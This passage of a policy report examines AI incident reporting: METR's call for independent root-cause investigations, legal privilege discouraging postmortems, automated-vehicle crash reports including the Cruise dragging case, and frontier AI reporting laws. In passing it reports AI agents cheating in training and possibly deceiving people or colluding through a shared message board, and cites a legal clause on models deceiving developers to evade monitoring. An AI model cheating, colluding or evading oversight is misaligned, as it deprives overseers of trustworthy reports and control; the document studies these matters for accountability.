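METR's proposals deal with this by separating routine records from in-depth investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. The investigators would ask how far the misbehaviour went, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also try to trace the behaviour to specific parts of training and judge whether the developer's planned fix would work.

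For this they would need to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents.

METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests starting with narrower ones to establish the basic facts.

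The review at OpenAI was closer to one of these early investigations. The reviewers had transcripts and interviews, but they could not run the main model. Their scope did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or checking OpenAI's own report. That report covers the training at length, including the finding that rewards had reinforced the cheating.

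## Does legal exposure deter written records more in AI than in security?

An AI agent's transcript is saved automatically, but someone has to decide to write a postmortem, and a company's lawyers may advise against it. If a US lawsuit gets far enough, the plaintiff can make the company hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery, and an engineer's frank account of what went wrong can become the plaintiff's best evidence.

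Legal exposure, rather than time pressure, may explain why security records are thin. A responder may leave the lessons field blank because they are rushing to restore service, or on purpose after speaking to a lawyer.

### What legal privilege protects

Two kinds of legal privilege keep some documents out of discovery. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including those with consultants the lawyer needs to advise the client. Work-product protection covers material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit.

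Both parts depend on why a document was written. Many courts ask whether its main purpose was legal advice, or whether somebody would have written much the same document if no lawsuit were expected. A good incident report does badly on these tests. It explains how an attacker got in and how to stop the next one, which a company wants to know whether or not anybody sues, so the report looks like ordinary business.

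Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, review how US courts have applied the tests to investigations of breaches. The outcomes are hard to predict:

| Company | Could it withhold the material? | What counted with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Experian, 2017 | Yes | The report went to outside lawyers, and the company's own response team got only a redacted version |
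| Dominion Dental, 2019 | No | The investigators' contract was almost the same as before the breach, and the company had publicised the hire to reassure customers |
| Capital One, 2020 | No | The company could not show that the report would have been different without a lawsuit in prospect, and dozens of technical staff received it |
| Clark Hill (a law firm), 2021 | No | The report included security recommendations and went to IT staff and the FBI |
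| Rutter's, 2021 | No | The contract was for finding out whether a breach had happened, and the investigators worked alongside IT staff |
| Marriott, 2021 | Yes | The investigators had the narrow job of helping lawyers deal with regulators and expected lawsuits |

The Capital One ruling alarmed lawyers because the company had followed standard practice. The day after it discovered a breach affecting 100 million customers, it hired a law firm. Capital One and the firm then hired the security company Mandiant to investigate at the lawyers' direction. Mandiant's report went to the lawyers first. It gave a timeline, identified the controls that had failed and listed what Capital One should fix. The court still ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers who were suing.

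Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, and plaintiffs can often get system logs. An AI developer's transcripts would presumably count as system logs. Legal caution is therefore unlikely to stop a developer from having transcripts, but it could easily stop someone from writing down what the transcripts mean.

### What lawyers advise after a breach

*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) uses 69 interviews to study how this affects incident response. Of these, 28 were with lawyers, 20 with technical responders, 16 with people in insurance and five with others, such as regulators. Schwarcz and colleagues draw on the same interviews, so the two papers count as one body of evidence.

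Lawyers often run the response to a security breach. At least four million US firms had cyber insurance in 2020, and an insured firm that discovers a breach typically calls a hotline run by a law firm. The lawyers then often hire the investigators. At CrowdStrike, a large security company, outside lawyers directed 49% of investigations in 2020.

None of the 23 lawyers questioned in detail always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of cases had a written report before the Capital One ruling and at most 25% did afterwards. An investigator said that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". One regulator had mostly stopped asking for reports because there usually weren't any.

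When investigators do write a report, the lawyers shape it. One lawyer's guidelines were "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing over whether a report could call a server vulnerable. Lawyers are especially wary of written recommendations, because if investigators recommend nine improvements and the client makes three, a plaintiff in a later case can point to the other six. Most of the lawyers preferred to pass recommendations on orally or in slides.

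Avoiding written reports makes incident data less accurate as well as less complete. Insurers who relied on oral summaries complained that the information was often wrong by the time it reached them. The bias in which cases are written up may be an even bigger problem. Several lawyers said they were unlikely to want a report when the client's security had been very poor. The worst failures are then the least likely to have a report, and anyone who studies the reports that exist will get too favourable a picture of why breaches happen.

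Many of the lawyers thought spoken recommendations were good enough, and some said written ones were often boilerplate or a sales pitch for further services. Investigators disagreed. One pointed out that a client who needs to block 7,000 internet addresses needs the list in writing. Another said a written report helps IT directors persuade their managers to pay for improvements.

These interviews are good evidence of what US breach lawyers advise, but they cannot establish how common each practice is or whether clients' security suffers. The researchers did not interview companies' in-house lawyers, who would probably matter most at a large AI developer. They had only anecdotal information about other countries, where lawyers seemed less central. The two papers differ on whether the researchers recorded any of the interviews, so some quotations may be close notes rather than exact words.

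### Lawyers or haste

Haste should leave the thinnest records in the most urgent cases, while legal caution should leave them in the cases most likely to reach court, where extra time would not improve the records. The remedies also conflict, because Grispos's improved form included a question about which existing controls should have prevented the incident, and a cautious lawyer would want nobody to answer that in writing.

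Legal caution is a rather poor explanation for the blank fields in routine incident records at the financial company that Grispos studied. Handlers there usually answered the new form's questions about lessons, which would be odd if they had been told not to write lessons down. The company was also British, and its records predate the Capital One ruling by years. Legal caution better explains missing reports on recent US breaches. At a US company, busy handlers could write little while lawyers also discouraged the formal report that might have made up for it.

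The lawyers may also be exaggerating the legal risk, although the reports they veto are missing either way. Schwarcz and colleagues point out that few breaches lead to lawsuits and few of those lawsuits reach discovery. They suggest that the law firms most committed to confidentiality, which handle many small breaches for insurers, may partly be protecting their own business.

### Why AI companies might write least

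Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, applies similar reasoning to AI. Companies have not contributed incident data to a shared system in the way the project had hoped, and McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, offers an explanation with four premises:

1. A record of an AI incident documents harm.
2. Harm is the basis of a claim under tort law, which lets people sue for damages over wrongful injury.
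3. A company that writes such a record may have to produce it in court.
4. Companies are the best placed to understand why their AI systems fail.

McGregor concludes that the organisations that understand AI failures best are also the most reluctant to document them.

The premise about harm is true of entries in the AI Incident Database, but many useful records inside a company describe no harm. McGregor calls bug reports, user complaints and reports of model flaws "incident analogues" and says that many companies collect them. The milder label offers limited legal protection. If a bug tracker shows that a company knew in March about a fault that injured someone in June, the injured person's lawyer can use that record even if nobody called the fault an incident. A record of a near miss is also awkward for the company because it is evidence of a warning.

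The premise about tort law is correct, but the explanation of the cause creates more legal risk than any other part of the record, including the description of the harm. The family of someone who died already knows about the death. They usually lack evidence that the product caused it and that the company knew of the danger or could have prevented it. An explanation of the cause can supply that evidence, and it is also the part later analysts need most.

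Current lawsuits support this. According to Tech Policy Press, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. It also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

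If a state accuses a company of misrepresenting its product's safety, internal incident records are relevant to what the company knew when it made its claims. McGregor's argument concerns tort law, so if anything it understates the legal exposure. In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers. Claims Journal reports that they want to block further development of the most advanced models, rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, and cite company leaders' own warnings. Plaintiffs could cite an engineer's written warning in the same way.

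McGregor's own examples are more mixed. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other suits waiting on the result, but the case was not about an AI incident in the usual sense. Character.AI, a chatbot company, settled a case over a teenager's suicide, but a settlement does not establish liability. Still, the companies' lawyers will have noticed the trend, and it may continue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes draft legislation from a House Democrat that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

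The breach rulings strongly support the claim that a company may have to hand over its records. But a US company that expects a lawsuit also has to keep the relevant documents, which could matter a lot at AI companies that would otherwise delete users' conversations. Legal exposure can therefore protect existing records while discouraging staff from adding to them.

The claim that companies understand the causes best is only partly true. A developer knows its model, but a hospital using a sepsis alert knows its own settings and what happened to the patient. The patient could sue either one, so each has a reason to leave the explaining to the other.

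Even if all four premises hold, McGregor's evidence better supports the conclusion that companies share little than that they write little. Nobody appears to have interviewed AI developers' lawyers and engineers as Woods and colleagues interviewed people who handle breaches, though this would be the most direct way to find out whether legal exposure deters written records.

### Victim or maker

A company that suffers a breach is usually the victim of a crime, even if its customers then sue it for careless security. In its incident report, it can put much of the blame on the attacker. When a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, there may be no attacker, and the developer has to explain the cause by describing what was wrong with its own product. This should make lawyers more nervous about root cause analysis at an AI developer than at a breached company.

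Timing also makes it harder for AI developers to keep their records out of court. A breach investigation begins after a definite event, when a lawsuit may already be foreseeable, so some of the work can qualify for protection. Much of a developer's safety monitoring continues whether or not anyone has complained. It resembles the security audits that companies commission before a breach, which courts rarely protect. When the health insurer Premera tried to withhold audits that predated its 2015 breach, the court called them "normal business functions".

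But the same audits suggest that a lack of privilege doesn't necessarily ruin the records. Most people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought that companies commissioned audits anyway, because finding weaknesses mattered more than the legal risk. Some lawyers did tone down the wording or keep a damning audit in draft. An AI developer may also decide to investigate despite the legal risk, since a fault it doesn't understand could reappear in its next model.

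OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach is relevant to both fields because OpenAI was both the agents' developer and one of their victims. The investigation had the structure that breach lawyers recommend. OpenAI's technical report lists its outside counsel and experts "retained to assist counsel, including CrowdStrike" among its key partners. Yet OpenAI published a detailed account of the causes, the lessons and the changes it planned, much of which a typical breach lawyer would not have wanted written down.

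However, OpenAI had less to gain from silence than usual. Hugging Face had already published its own account and had its own logs of the attack, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. One of the breach lawyers asked for a full report only when attackers had taken no personal information that the client would have to disclose, so even by that lawyer's standard, this case was relatively safe to write up.

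The published report also doesn't show what is in the lawyers' files. In its introduction, OpenAI says CrowdStrike helped validate findings and identify changes to technology, policies and procedures. Under the reasoning in the Capital One case, a court could well treat this work as ordinary business and order OpenAI to hand over whatever CrowdStrike wrote.

A harder test would be a case in which a user has died and the family is suing. An equally frank postmortem there would be strong evidence that developers can keep good records despite the legal risk. For now, legal exposure probably discourages written explanations of harm to users more in AI than in security. There is little reason to expect a difference for incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which are close to ordinary security incidents.

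### What employees risk

Individual employees also decide what to write. An engineer who writes "we ignored two warnings" creates a legal risk for the company and perhaps for themselves. Whistleblower laws can reduce the personal risk. California's AI safety law includes such protections, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted.

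Even a strong whistleblower law would have a limited effect on everyday records, because it matters most once someone has decided to raise an alarm. Good incident records need many candid notes from people who don't plan to raise one.

A dispute at OpenAI may have made its staff more careful. On 9 October 2026 the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI says an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", while the researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported hearing that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In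 a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the investigation. Staff who believe that their colleagues lost their jobs for being open may write more guardedly even if OpenAI's account is accurate. But the dispute is about how the three handled and shared information, so an employee could reasonably conclude that frank notes are safe if they stay inside the company. The letter is evidence of fear, but there appears to be no published evidence that OpenAI's staff have changed what they write.

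### Separating the lesson from the evidence

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, lawyers might have turned an engineer's account of how the agents communicated into a rule that no test may give agents a shared place to write. This would give the engineers the fix while leaving a plaintiff little to quote. McGregor is working with the organisation Arcadia Impact on how to design such a process.

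However, the rule leaves out why the problem arose, which is the information Grispos found missing when he tried to trace root causes. An engineer who doesn't know the reason for a rule may drop it, or follow it and recreate the problem some other way. Breach investigators also said that lawyers often made errors when passing on technical advice. The rule might not be privileged either, since improving a product is a business purpose. US evidence law does limit the use of later safety improvements as proof of earlier fault, but Schwarcz and colleagues warn that this limit may not cover recommendations a company never carried out.

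For security, Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege that would apply after any breach, whether or not a lawyer ran the response. It would cover messages among a company's own technical staff, and the company would not lose it by sharing the material with insurers, auditors or regulators. In return, breached companies would have to disclose specified evidence about the breach. In Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity*, written after the Clark Hill ruling, a litigator also calls on Congress to create a new privilege.

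Woods and colleagues raise the main objection, that people whose data a company had mishandled would find it harder to win compensation. The duty to disclose evidence is meant to prevent this. That duty might be easier to meet in AI, where transcripts already record much of what an agent did. But the privilege would be harder to define, because a breach is a fairly clear trigger, while a chatbot may harm someone gradually over months of conversation. A developer could also call almost any internal discussion of its model's faults "incident response".

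Woods and colleagues also suggest an easier step, in which insurers ask investigators to document and share low-profile incidents that are unlikely to end in court. The nearest equivalent in AI would be near misses in testing, where no user was injured. Records of near misses could still come up in a later case, but the immediate legal risk is small and other developers would find them useful.

### Protected sharing and H.R. 9333

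US law already protects some sharing of security information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious file's fingerprint, and defences against the attack. A company that uses the right government channel and removes personal information does not give up privilege or become liable for sharing. But Schwarcz and colleagues note that the Act does not stop plaintiffs in other lawsuits from obtaining the same information. It also does nothing to make companies write the information down.

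A company would also need to check that the Act was in force before relying on it, because it expired at the end of September 2025 and lapsed for about six weeks before Congress revived it temporarily. A similar law for AI would probably work better for attacks on AI systems than for failures of the systems themselves. A malicious file's fingerprint reveals little about whether the victim was careless, but the cause of a model's failure may give a plaintiff most of their case.

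McGregor recommends that governments start with AI security incidents, partly for this reason. Governments have coordinated security data for decades, and collecting it provokes less political resistance than collecting evidence that could make powerful companies liable. McGregor also wants governments to label the data clearly as security data, to avoid conflict between the security and safety communities. But security reporting would miss most of the harms in the complaints against OpenAI, such as delusions and suicides, where companies have the strongest legal reasons to say little.

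One possible start is the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 June 2026. The House Science Committee approved it later that month without a dissenting vote. As of early December, the full House does not appear to have voted on it, and the bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. An earlier bill on AI incident reporting from the same lead sponsor also passed the committee, as the Office of Congresswoman Ross announced in September 2024, but it never became law.

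H.R. 9333 would have NIST run a voluntary programme and set up a national database of AI "flaws". The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate a policy on, for example, safety or security. A flaw need not involve harm, so a company could report one without recording that it had hurt anyone, which avoids McGregor's first premise. For incidents, NIST would only bring interested groups together to agree on definitions and consider whether voluntary tracking is useful and worth the cost.

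The amended bill offers no protection from liability, no privilege and no guarantee of confidentiality, so a report to the database could later help to prove in court that the company knew about a flaw. A company whose lawyers worry about this could decline to take part. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) describes a separate bill from the same month that would require companies to report the most serious incidents.

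## Do mandatory reports produce usable data? Evidence from automated vehicles and medical devices

H.R. 9333 would not require companies to disclose flaws in their AI. By contrast, since 2021, companies that make or run automated vehicles in the United States have had to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Five years of these reports show what information companies provide when reporting is mandatory.

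### Who reports, and when

NHTSA's Standing General Order imposes the duty to report only on the companies it names, 106 of them as of May 2026. It covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance systems. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed, but a human driver has to pay attention the whole time.

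Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash on a public road counts if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds beforehand until the crash ended. The deadline depends on how serious the crash was:

- **Five days** if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. If the vehicle had an automated driving system, a tow-away also counts.
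- **The 15th of the next month** for less serious crashes of automated driving systems, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the vehicle struck something or was the only one involved.

The time limit for reporting starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a newspaper or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost the company $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

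The form covers the vehicle, the road, the damage, the injuries and the system in use. It also has a free-text narrative for what happened before, during and after the crash. Companies must complete every field, so the blanks that Grispos counted at the financial company can't occur here, but companies can enter "unknown" in some fields.

Until June 2025, the order gave companies one day to report a serious crash and required updates at fixed intervals, even if nothing had changed. Several companies could also have to report the same crash. The 2025 amendment extended the deadline to five days, limited updates to materially new information, and removed fields that NHTSA did not consider critical to safety. It also usually lets one company report for all those involved.

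### A system for early warning

NHTSA wants the reports mainly to decide which crashes to investigate. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, calls the order an "early-warning mechanism". The notice estimates that each report takes two hours of staff time, including one hour from an engineer and 20 minutes each from an engineering manager, an information manager and a lawyer. That is enough time to describe a crash, but rarely enough to explain why it happened.

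NHTSA declined suggestions from the public that it also collect near misses and have somebody verify the reports. Reporting near misses would mean more work for companies, and verification would delay reports that NHTSA wants "while the evidence is still fresh". However, NHTSA compares the reports with police records, press coverage and complaints, and investigates some crashes itself. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give it another chance to consider these suggestions.

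The decision on verification is reasonable for an early warning, since NHTSA can resolve a false alarm with a few phone calls, while people may die if a warning comes late. It is less helpful to someone who downloads the data two years later and needs to know which statements are true.

### Problems with the data

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page from which anyone can download the reports, warns of several problems.

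One crash can produce several reports, because companies send updates and two companies with different information may both report it. NHTSA tries to link these reports with a shared number, but this can fail if a field such as the vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong.

Robotaxis have many sensors and usually send their data to the company. Many cars with Level 2 systems record much less, and their manufacturers may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. A manufacturer with better data may therefore report more crashes even if its cars are no more dangerous.

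Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. These are among the most useful fields for working out why a system failed. NHTSA sees the full text, so redaction harms outside researchers more than the regulator.

Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Without the mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate.

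A company must update its report if it learns something new, but it does not have to seek new information. NHTSA expects updates for only about 4% of the five-day reports on automated driving systems and 9% of those on Level 2 systems. Some crashes are simple enough that the first report is complete. In other cases, the company may find the cause later, and the public record improves only if someone there recognises that the narrative needs changing.

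### What researchers have learned anyway

Researchers have still used the data to answer the important question of how crashes of driverless vehicles compare with those of human drivers. Their study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund.

They began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. After they removed duplicates and outdated versions, 977 incidents remained. They then excluded about a quarter of these, because the incident had not happened on a public road, a human had been driving, or it was not really a crash. (One vehicle had been struck by the arm of a parking gate.)

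Human drivers don't report every scrape to the police, but companies had to report even very minor contacts to NHTSA. To account for this difference, the researchers read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the vehicle's expensive sensors and company branding. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the remaining crashes.

Researchers could then calculate a crash rate for Waymo, the robotaxi company that publishes its mileage voluntarily. Its driverless vehicles had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years, and they ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often.

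These figures depend on the researchers' judgement and on mileage data from Waymo. If the researchers were too strict in judging which crashes would have led to a call to the police, they made Waymo look safer than it is. But if Waymo's crash rate were really no lower, they would have had to leave out about two-thirds of the Waymo crashes that belonged in the comparison, which seems unlikely. The result can't be extended to companies that do not publish their mileage.

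The narratives were good enough for this purpose in all but two of the incidents left after the exclusions. The handlers at the financial company did much worse with their lessons field, but identifying a missing security control is also much harder than describing minor vehicle damage.

The work was slow, and the researchers say that reading every narrative will become unsustainable as the number of vehicles grows. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) proposed judging data quality by whether a researcher can download the latest file, run a program and get usable results, which it called impossible at present. It asked for one up-to-date record per crash, monthly mileage, and an end to the redaction of whole narratives. It also wanted companies to be more specific than "minor damage", which sometimes seemed to mean a scratched bumper and sometimes a broken rear windshield.

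NHTSA did not change the order. It replied that the system is not meant for comparing companies and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. But it said it would consider better ways to present the data.

### The Cruise crash

Judging how serious a crash was requires only a fair description. Using the reports to understand what the automated system did wrong is harder, and the best-documented attempt went badly.

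On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how Cruise had dealt with regulators. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, makes it possible to compare what the company knew with what it told NHTSA:

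| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 October, 2:23 a.m. | Cruise's incident database has photos from the scene, some of them showing how far the vehicle had moved |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer tells colleagues in an incident channel that the vehicle moved after the collision, apparently with the pedestrian underneath |
| 6:00 a.m. | Staff discuss the dragging at a meeting of more than 100 people |
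| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs NHTSA but does not mention the dragging, and the part of the video that shows it does not play |
| Early afternoon | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files its one-day report, which omits the dragging |
| 10 October | Cruise files its ten-day report, which says there are "no updates" and omits the dragging again |
| 3 November | Cruise's 30-day report says the vehicle pulled the pedestrian forward |

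The omission came out because Cruise was not the only source of information. NHTSA staff saw the dragging when they watched the video. San Francisco officials noticed it that afternoon, in the one meeting where the video played properly, and asked about it. *Forbes* reported it on 6 October, quoting a local politician. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which Cruise had also briefed, says it learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the vehicle's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it.

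Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter, to submit a plan for better reporting and meet the regulator every quarter. The California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Federal prosecutors brought a criminal charge over the report to NHTSA. Cruise settled it in November 2024 with a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors pursue the charge if Cruise breaks the terms.

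### Haste, lawyers or bad records

Poor internal records do not explain the omission. Cruise had photos, sensor data and a 45-second video from nine cameras. Its engineers had also charted the vehicle's movements and shown the chart to senior managers about two hours before the company filed its one-day report.

The information didn't reach the person who wrote the report. Cruise had assigned it to a paralegal, who told Quinn Emanuel that he did not know about the dragging. For the ten-day report, he asked colleagues whether there were any updates on the incident or on the pedestrian's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", referring only to her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions, checked the incident database, saw no updates and filed the report. Because he had decided that nothing had changed, Cruise's rules did not require anyone to review it.

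As with the message board at OpenAI, the company had the evidence, but the people who needed it either lacked it or did not recognise its importance.

The one-day deadline does little to excuse the omission, because Cruise filed almost seven hours early and left out the same information a week later. Responders were in a hurry, but mostly to correct news stories that blamed Cruise for the initial collision. Senior managers concentrated on showing that the human driver had caused it. This somewhat resembles putting repair first in security incident response, but Cruise was trying to repair its reputation.

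Legal caution is harder to rule out. Several people who dealt with the one-day report were lawyers, including the deputy general counsel. According to notes from a meeting that morning, she considered the dragging the "biggest issue". The edits to the draft included changing "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but Quinn Emanuel found no discussion of whether to add the dragging. Later, one lawyer argued that even the 30-day report did not need to mention the dragging, because a separate recall notice would cover it. The chief legal officer overruled the lawyer after GM pressed for a fuller account.

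Some staff believed that the report only had to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred. They were wrong, because the instructions required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but a mistake like this might lead a company to treat a report as a formality. Lawyers worried about a lawsuit would also have had little reason to send NHTSA the full video on the same day.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a misunderstanding of Cruise's obligations to them. It found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Yet according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.

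Neither source is conclusive. Cruise had a strong incentive to accept the prosecutors' terms, and Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) also points out that the firm quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but says nothing about GM's. GM's intervention led to the corrected report, so other companies might have learned from an account of how GM spotted the problem.

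### Would the current rules have helped?

Under the 2025 amendment, Cruise would have had five days to write its first report. By then the paralegal might have heard about the dragging, at least from *Forbes*. But the amendment also removed the fixed dates for updates, which had given Cruise two more chances to review its account. Cruise corrected the account only at the second, although by then California had suspended its permits and GM was asking questions. A company must now update its narrative when it has materially new information, which works only if someone connects that information with the old report.

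The video was a better safeguard than any of the deadlines. NHTSA had asked for it the morning after the crash and could use it to check Cruise's account without relying on anyone's summary. The equivalent for an AI agent would be the transcript, ideally with a log that the agent could not alter. A regulator that received this raw record along with the company's narrative could catch omissions, even innocent ones.

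### Medical devices

In US healthcare, manufacturers must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but much other reporting of harm to patients is voluntary. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that healthcare's use of voluntary reporting led to missing incidents and to data that analysts could not compare. They contrast this with transport, where independent boards investigate accidents and look for root causes.

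Their finding concerns healthcare in general, so it does not show how many of the FDA's reports on AI-enabled devices are incomplete or list a failure in the wrong category. Crash reports can't be used to determine this either.

If the form was designed for hardware, though, it will probably miss some AI failures. When an infusion pump's motor fails, a nurse can see that the pump has stopped, and an engineer can take it apart. Suppose instead that a hospital changes the units in which its laboratory reports a blood test, and an AI sepsis alert misreads the new values. No part has broken and the software is running as its developer wrote it, so somebody filling in a form about malfunctions might honestly conclude that there was nothing to report.

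A change in how people use the device can have the same effect. If a hospital starts using a tool on children that its developer tested only on adults, the tool may perform badly even though the tool itself has not changed. The error may also be invisible in any single case, because a patient whom the alert failed to flag looks much like a patient whose illness was hard to spot. The pattern appears only when somebody compares many patients before and after the change. A form that covers one event at a time is poorly suited to catching such errors. It would at least need fields for recent changes to the data and the kind of patient involved.

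### What compulsion adds

Crash reports have an advantage here because a collision is hard to miss. Mandatory reporting has clearly captured crashes that would otherwise have left no public trace. The IIHS study found 977 incidents involving highly automated vehicles in three and a half years, most of them too minor for a police report or a newspaper article. That is about two-thirds as many incidents as the AI Incident Database had collected for all kinds of AI by mid-2026. Mandatory reporting therefore largely removes the dependence on the press, at least for events that the company knows about and the rules define clearly.

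Mandatory reporting is less useful for explaining incidents. NHTSA says that reports on Level 2 systems have contributed to numerous investigations, which counts as success for an early-warning system, but the explanations come from the investigations. Cruise prepared its one-day report in part of an afternoon. The engineering firm it hired to find the root cause of the crash finished its analysis in December, too late for any form with a five-day deadline.

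The threat of penalties does not guarantee a full account either. Cruise filed its first two reports on time, and both would have passed a check for blank fields because they had a narrative in the right place. According to its consent order with NHTSA, Cruise later reviewed its earlier reports and found four that needed more detail about what the automated system had done. Four may be a small share of the total, but Cruise was reviewing its own work after a public scandal. Other companies have had less reason to look, and without routine verification, outsiders cannot tell how many of their narratives have similar gaps.

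AI developers would probably find it easier than Cruise did to write a formally complete but uninformative report. A crash happens at a specific time and place, police often attend, and the other driver may have recorded it. When a chatbot gives someone harmful advice and the company's report lacks detail, the regulator may have nothing to compare it with.

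## What the new frontier AI reporting laws collect

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, now have reporting duties. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan identify California and New York as the first US states to pass laws requiring transparency from these developers. Illinois followed in 2026, and the European Union has two sets of rules. The laws differ in which events a company must report, and even more in how much it must disclose about why an event happened.

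### Serious incidents and critical safety incidents

The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". These are cases where an AI system has directly or indirectly led to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. The sepsis alert in Nevada would not qualify, because the nurse and the physician prevented the harm.

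California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or SB 53, uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
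- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a risk counts as catastrophic if it would kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone is harmed.

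New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) now uses California's definition. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version was tied to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in California's law, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as nearly identical.

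| Law | First report due | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | National market surveillance authority | August 2026 in the Act as passed |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 |
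| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, whichever authority is appropriate | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | State government | January 2027 |

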